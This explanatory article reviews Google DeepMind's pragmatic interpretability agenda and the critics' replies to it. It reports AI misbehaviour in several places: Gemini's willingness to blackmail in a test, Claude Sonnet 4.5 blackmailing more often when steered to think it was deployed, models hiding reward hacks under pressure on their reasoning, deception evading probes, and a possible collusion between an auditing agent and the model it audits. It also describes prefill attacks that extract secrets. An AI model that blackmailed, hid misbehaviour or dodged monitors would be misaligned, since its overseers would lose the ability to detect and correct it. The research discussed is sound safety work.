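Probes take far less compute than having a second language model read every output, and they might also detect a subtle plan that a weaker monitoring model would miss. Google DeepMind still sees plenty of room for improvement. Obeso and colleagues built a dataset for detecting hallucinations and produced the best probes available for that purpose. Simple probes work poorly on long texts, and probes that use attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens, work better.

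Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the team has since helped build probes into Google's production safeguards against misuse of Gemini. The change was complex and touched many parts of the company's infrastructure. Google managed it partly because it had begun planning for severe risks well before it needed the safeguards.

Deception is harder to detect than misuse because researchers have few examples they can confidently label as lies. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still considered tests that a deceptive model could not fool to be hugely important and very intractable. Their team has built tests from real deployment situations, which may catch early scheming models but probably not very competent ones. The use of probes in production is therefore little evidence of whether they work against scheming.

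### Extracting secret knowledge

Google DeepMind also wants ways to extract information that a model has but will not reveal. Researchers usually practise on models trained to keep a particular secret, and Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues have released theirs. Researchers can also try to extract harmful knowledge from a model that has learned to refuse requests for it. According to Google DeepMind, prefill attacks were the best method for eliciting secrets, even though they do not use the model's internals. Having the model write the user's next message can also reveal information it would withhold as the assistant.

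Cywiński and colleagues had trained one of these practice models, a version of Gemma 2, to assume that its user is a woman, for instance when asked what to wear to a wedding. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an AI agent compared this model with the original and never found the assumption. It did find that the altered model gave shorter, plainer answers and less often mentioned being an AI when safety was at stake. Spot checks suggested that several of these differences were real, and the team blamed the model organism, whose training had apparently damaged it in other ways. This supports Nanda's caution about exploring such models freely, but it is a weaker defence of the agent, since an auditor looking for the secret would not have found it.

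### Model diffing and the team's 2026 updates

Model diffing means comparing two models and interpreting how they differ. Anthropic likens it to editing a new edition of an encyclopaedia with a change tracker, which saves rereading unchanged entries. Some methods use SAEs to find differences, while others use a language model to describe them from the two models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, found that simple versions of the language-model approach can compete with the SAE methods.

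The agent that missed the secret belongs to this simpler family, and the team described it in the second of its informal updates. Working only from the models' outputs, it writes its own prompts, requests up to five answers from each model at a time, and has at most ten turns to find a consistent difference or report that there is none. It found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline details when it refused a request about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about a brave person of some profession.

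Google DeepMind tested the agent on problems with known answers. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. When one model followed a hidden rule, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, the agent was better at finding the odd behaviour than at working out what triggered it. On subtler changes, such as a switch between two and four spaces of indentation in code, it almost always did better than an agent that saw only the altered model. By July 2026, several of Google DeepMind's alignment projects had used the tool.

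The third update, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), compares stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, and RL normally follows. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. The SFT-only and released versions behaved very similarly on measures that included reward hacking, evaluation awareness and harmful answers. The team had not expected this, and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models. One commenter suggested that Google's safety RL might be ineffective. Because both versions share the same pretraining, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

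Removing bad examples from the SFT data often doesn't help, though it should if SFT is responsible. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) looked for the source of two Gemini behaviors: refusing to believe that the year is 2026 and being willing to blackmail in a contrived test. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly published model. Both behaviors appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but they largely disappeared when the team used the original answers from Olmo's data.

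The team then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about the year, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. When prompts are deleted, the model apparently still learns related behaviour from the remaining examples, whereas a good replacement answer teaches it something else. This explanation is less certain for blackmail, because almost every replacement the team tried affected it. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that involved refusals increased it.

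The fifth update, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), describes an attempt to add good behaviour instead. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the traits it wanted, and then on conversations that demonstrated them. Training on the conversations worked well, even in tests unlike the training examples. From the documents, the model learned to list the traits before it reliably acted on them, and the team spent many weeks on that stage without a positive result. An early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests led it to ask even about "What is 1+1?". Each training example had looked reasonable, and the pattern was visible only across the whole dataset.

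None of these four updates relies on activations. They illustrate the team's wider definition of its field, and their results so far come more from controlled comparisons of behaviour than from looking inside the model.

### Automating interpretability

Google DeepMind wants AI systems to take over interpretability work so that the work can keep up if AI research accelerates. The team favours agents that use interpretability tools, and models trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in plain language. A highly capable agent might collude with the model it investigates, but the team thinks it can manage this risk on narrow tasks, for instance by using weaker models that people have more reason to trust.

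A fluent description of a model's activations can be wrong, or can come from the describing model's own knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that existing tests could not establish where the information in the descriptions came from, and that more targeted tests cast doubt on whether the descriptions were faithful. Better tests have begun to appear, such as WorkspaceBench, which uses 3,356 questions to measure how well tools that describe activations read the intermediate results of a forward pass. It is named after global workspace theory, which holds that specialist systems in the brain share information through one small channel. Anthropic found evidence that part of Claude's internal representations, which it calls the J-space, plays a similar role.

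Agents have had mixed results with these tools. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a Gemma model recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The agent had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The tools showed no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that generate text and models that only encode it. This suggested that adding the requirement would have no effect, and Gemma did keep recommending a model of the wrong type. In other cases, the tools misled the agent or missed an important cause.

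## The break with complete reverse-engineering, and the replies to it

The team used to aim for a complete account of how a network computes what it does. Its members hoped this would eventually make AGI safer, but in practice they focused on understanding networks. In the companion post, Google DeepMind concedes that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on that goal. It still describes reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" that may succeed with time and investment, and it doesn't ask anyone to stop, but it argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Wiblin had been blunter when he introduced the July interview, calling Nanda's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

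More controversially, the team wants reverse-engineering projects to show results on tasks, as its other projects must, and does not accept a lower approximation error as a result in itself. One reason is that models now cheat, deceive and notice when they are being tested, so researchers have real misbehaviour to study, and most existing techniques struggle with the long reasoning and tool use it involves. The team was also disappointed by what ambitious reverse-engineering work had achieved, including its own.

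### What sparse autoencoders could and could not do

Most of the evidence for that disappointment comes from SAEs. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a test they had expected SAEs to do well on. An ordinary probe reads the whole activation and can pick up chance patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a sparse probe, which reads only a few SAE components, to pick out the concepts that matter and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

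They trained both kinds on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The hard test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the hard test. A probe reading a single SAE component could not fit its training examples. A probe reading about 20 components did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

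| | Training prompts | New prompts, same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe's score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when the probe reads the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same loss after further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The lower rows show how approximation error affects a probe in practice. When an ordinary probe reads the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its performance drops very little on familiar prompts and over 25 times as much on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed for the unfamiliar prompts.

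Other studies had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAE probes occasionally did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error, which SAE researchers had been reducing, may be a poor guide to how well SAEs perform on useful tasks. Other groups reported poor results from using SAEs for steering or unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. There were exceptions, such as the slight advantage Anthropic researchers found for SAE probes in detecting biological misuse.

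SAEs did prove useful for discovery. While checking their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this, which also helped the ordinary probe and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. Even this advantage is uncertain, because Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws.

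Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing test could not show whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a detector that relies on few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Marks also thought that some of the results should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, because the better method in them was a linear probe used only as a classifier, which involves no interpretation. Nanda replied that several failed applications, together with the known defects of SAEs, had changed his mind. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should be easier to find good uses for them.

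The inference from SAEs to reverse-engineering in general is less secure. The team writes in a footnote to the companion post that SAEs have far too much approximation error to count as reverse-engineering, and that they describe representations, not mechanisms. The record of SAEs is therefore a good reason to put less effort into them, but a weaker reason to expect other attempts at complete reverse-engineering to fail.

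### Superposition and self-repair

The team also names two obstacles within the networks themselves. One is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In two dimensions, a network can store two concepts at right angles without interference. It can fit a third by placing the directions 120 degrees apart, but then a concept active at strength 1 also registers as −0.5 on each of the others. The network can still work if few concepts are active at once, but a researcher who looks at one neuron sees a mixture of concepts. The other obstacle, which makes the problem worse, is that a network can spread a concept over several layers, so that no single layer contains all of it.

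Researchers designed SAEs to undo this overlap. But larger SAEs keep revealing new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, which suggests to the team that interference is not the only cause. The team broadly thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained or only bound their effect.

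Self-repair makes the usual test of what a component does, disabling it and measuring how much the output changes, less reliable. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the score of the correct answer, and a later one subtracts 2 whenever that answer is already likely, for a total of 2. If researchers disable the first component, the later one stops subtracting and the total falls to 0. The measured drop is 2, half of what the first component contributed. Many parts of a large network can compensate like this, so a small change in the output does not prove that a component was unimportant.

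### Gao's case for full understanding

The critics discussed from here on were responding to the companion post or the pivot it announced, not to the agenda's list of research areas. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, posted *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on 5 December 2025 as a personal opinion. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each experiment yields a little information, and together they can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and exposes wrong assumptions the programmer had not thought to test. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to matter most where behaviour alone cannot distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming.

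Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until the fault disappears has the same problem. Google DeepMind replies that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, and that much of what interpretability researchers learn does not transfer well anyway.

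The two sides are closer on feedback than their labels suggest. Gao agrees that a field needs to measure its progress and proposes two kinds of test. One replaces a component's real activations with those predicted from a written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. The other checks whether a circuit, a small set of connected components, is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions. Gao takes the zero scores to mean there is plenty of room for improvement, though they also indicate how distant the goal is. The team would object that the tests measure the quality of an explanation without showing that the explanation is useful for anything.

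As evidence of progress, Gao compares an older circuit with newer ones. In 2022 researchers traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. With 64 channels per head, it had over 1,500 channels, and it left out the network's other main type of layer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also use a slightly stricter check, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text. The earlier work averaged over text from the task, which can leave useful hints in place.

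However, the two circuits come from different kinds of model. Gao's team trained new models to be sparse, with few connections between their parts, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing, ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. Even in the sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Gao next aims to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, and hopes that recurring patterns in it would make larger models easier to understand. Google DeepMind sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

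In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that ambitious results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not transfer to frontier models. The only work they cite for this dates from 2022, so the claim is weak evidence about progress in 2026. They also suggest that models designed to be interpretable belong partly to both camps, because they pursue full understanding through a practical change in how developers build models.

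A commenter under Gao's post doubted that full understanding was a coherent goal. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, no one can hold that much detail in mind. If the person may look up the relevant details for each question, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer before they could be certain of it. Gao could aim instead for answers that are much more reliable than pragmatic ones, but self-repair makes even this hard, and the commenter saw little reason to call such a goal ambitious. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, and the objection to promising certainty has little bearing on the value of the work on sparse circuits.

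### When models learn to hide from the signal

Another commenter on Gao's post defended ambitious work on the grounds that pragmatic methods tend to find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards concealment. For example, if developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects deception, training can reduce the penalty either by making the model honest or by moving the deceptive computation to a direction the probe does not measure. Developers can slow this evasion by using the signal only to choose between training methods, but that choice still favours models that evade the probe.

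In Google's small training run, pressure on the written reasoning made a model mention fewer of its reward hacks. This is a similar effect, but in text, so it is only indirect evidence about activations. The argument applies most directly to the agenda's fourth theory of change, using internals to shape training. A probe that monitors a finished model puts no pressure on it unless developers retrain the model whenever the probe raises an alarm.

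Full understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing its symptoms. The commenter thinks it may also be harder for a model to hide from. Barez and colleagues agree, rating the ambitious approach "high" for robustness to deception and the pragmatic one "medium", but they rate the ambitious approach "low" for scalability and expect its benefits only in the long term. These ratings are judgements, and the "high" rating assumes that the ambitious approach succeeds. The commenter suspects that the real disagreement is about whether it can succeed in time, and is willing to call research promising if it might produce useful results after ten years and a great deal of AI labour. The team plans over a similar period but gives extra weight to work that would be useful sooner.

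### Does planning for impact crowd out discovery?

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the way the companion post argues. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, he wrote that talk of theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories.

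Ngo then extended the complaint to AI safety as a whole, saying that everyone in the field seemed to have "given up" on solving the problem. After some pushback, Ngo distinguished three kinds of work: research that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, engineering that makes models safer without explaining intelligence, and science that might explain it. Ambitious interpretability had aimed at science, while pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering, and Ngo feared that much of the pragmatic work would end up as persuasion. For instance, a project to stop models from acting differently when tested could become a way to produce better evidence for company leaders.

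Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's who co-wrote the March 2025 results, answered that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. He said that monitoring chains of thought, AI control and the interpretability of reasoning models could each make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand. Ngo did not deny that engineering could reduce risk, but he thought success depended on luck and that engineering could easily do harm. He regarded only interpretability and theoretical work on the nature of agents as robustly good.

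Shah thought this fitted badly with Ngo's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. Shah argued that in a complex situation the chance of success usually follows an S-shaped curve as conditions improve, and that many modest improvements should help on the steep middle part. Shah accepted that any group in AI safety, including scientists, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expected engineering to reduce risk overall. They did not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether people can tell which small steps are improvements. Famous discoveries are poor evidence on that because people remember the ones that worked. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

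David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, gave a gentler defence of science at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who turned fine glass into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into better telescope lenses. The Venetian senators valued his telescope for spotting ships, but he turned it on the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a comparable opportunity, because researchers now have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. He thinks the most important aim of interpretability is to help people understand the world as AI takes over more of the thinking, and he ranks detecting deception below it.

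A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he was already absorbed in the debate over whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is close to the companion post's advice to explore where something important is likely to turn up, though a two-week limit could still have stopped Galileo if his first lenses had been poor.

The best evidence for curiosity-driven research is the example that opens Google DeepMind's case for pragmatism in the companion post, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jack Lindsey's team began that work by wondering, without a task in mind, what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They then found that it blackmailed more often. The measurable result came at the end, as it did in their study of the assistant character.

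The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. It replies that every field must divide its effort between exploring new ideas and exploiting those that already work. Persevering with a great idea is much easier than knowing which ideas are great, and months of work that lead nowhere feel much like months that end in success. The time limit is meant to force a conscious decision. Researchers who fail with one approach can try another on the same problem, and work with slow feedback, such as designing new architectures, should get more time.

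This answers the charge that the team gives up on hard problems, but it doesn't show that the field has too much curiosity-driven work. The argument for moving the next researcher away from such work depends on that claim. The team believes there is too much because many researchers enjoy such work most, but admits it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular has too many researchers.

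### Overdue, or unstable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the pivot came years late. In a comment on the companion post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing it openly, since "most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and blamed the field's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, one of its founders. Many readers disagreed, which surprised Hendrycks.

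The comment linked to an earlier article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), which argued that the field had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it rested on a flawed assumption. The article stated that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability that March. In fact, the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs and planned to continue other interpretability work. The companion post also lists findings that contradict the article's broad verdict on the field, including signs that models plan ahead. A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds cases in which interpretability led to better AI systems, including a leading image classifier in 2013. These cases show that the field can be useful, but most of them concern performance and provide little evidence about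 safety.

In 2026, the blogger yogesh raised the opposite worry, that the compromise will not hold. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability work can be judged by whether it helps people understand a model or by whether it improves a metric. Pragmatic researchers put extra effort into working with internals but compete against simpler methods that avoid it. Only projects that win on the metric survive, whether or not anyone has learned something about the model, and in time people stop tracking understanding.

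The blogger's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the text may describe structure that is not there. For these reasons, yogesh thinks the tool fails to explain the mechanism and might also fail as a safety monitor.

The companion post contains part of an answer to the blogger's worry. Google DeepMind distinguishes projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding. Only a new method has to beat simpler ones, so a researcher can also make progress by explaining something. The team also does not insist on studying a model's internals, so it can skip that work when a prompt is enough. However, it considers most of the field's contributions to safety to be methods, because facts about today's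 models are rarely useful in themselves. Most pragmatic projects will therefore have to compete with simpler techniques, and the blogger's worry applies to all of those projects.
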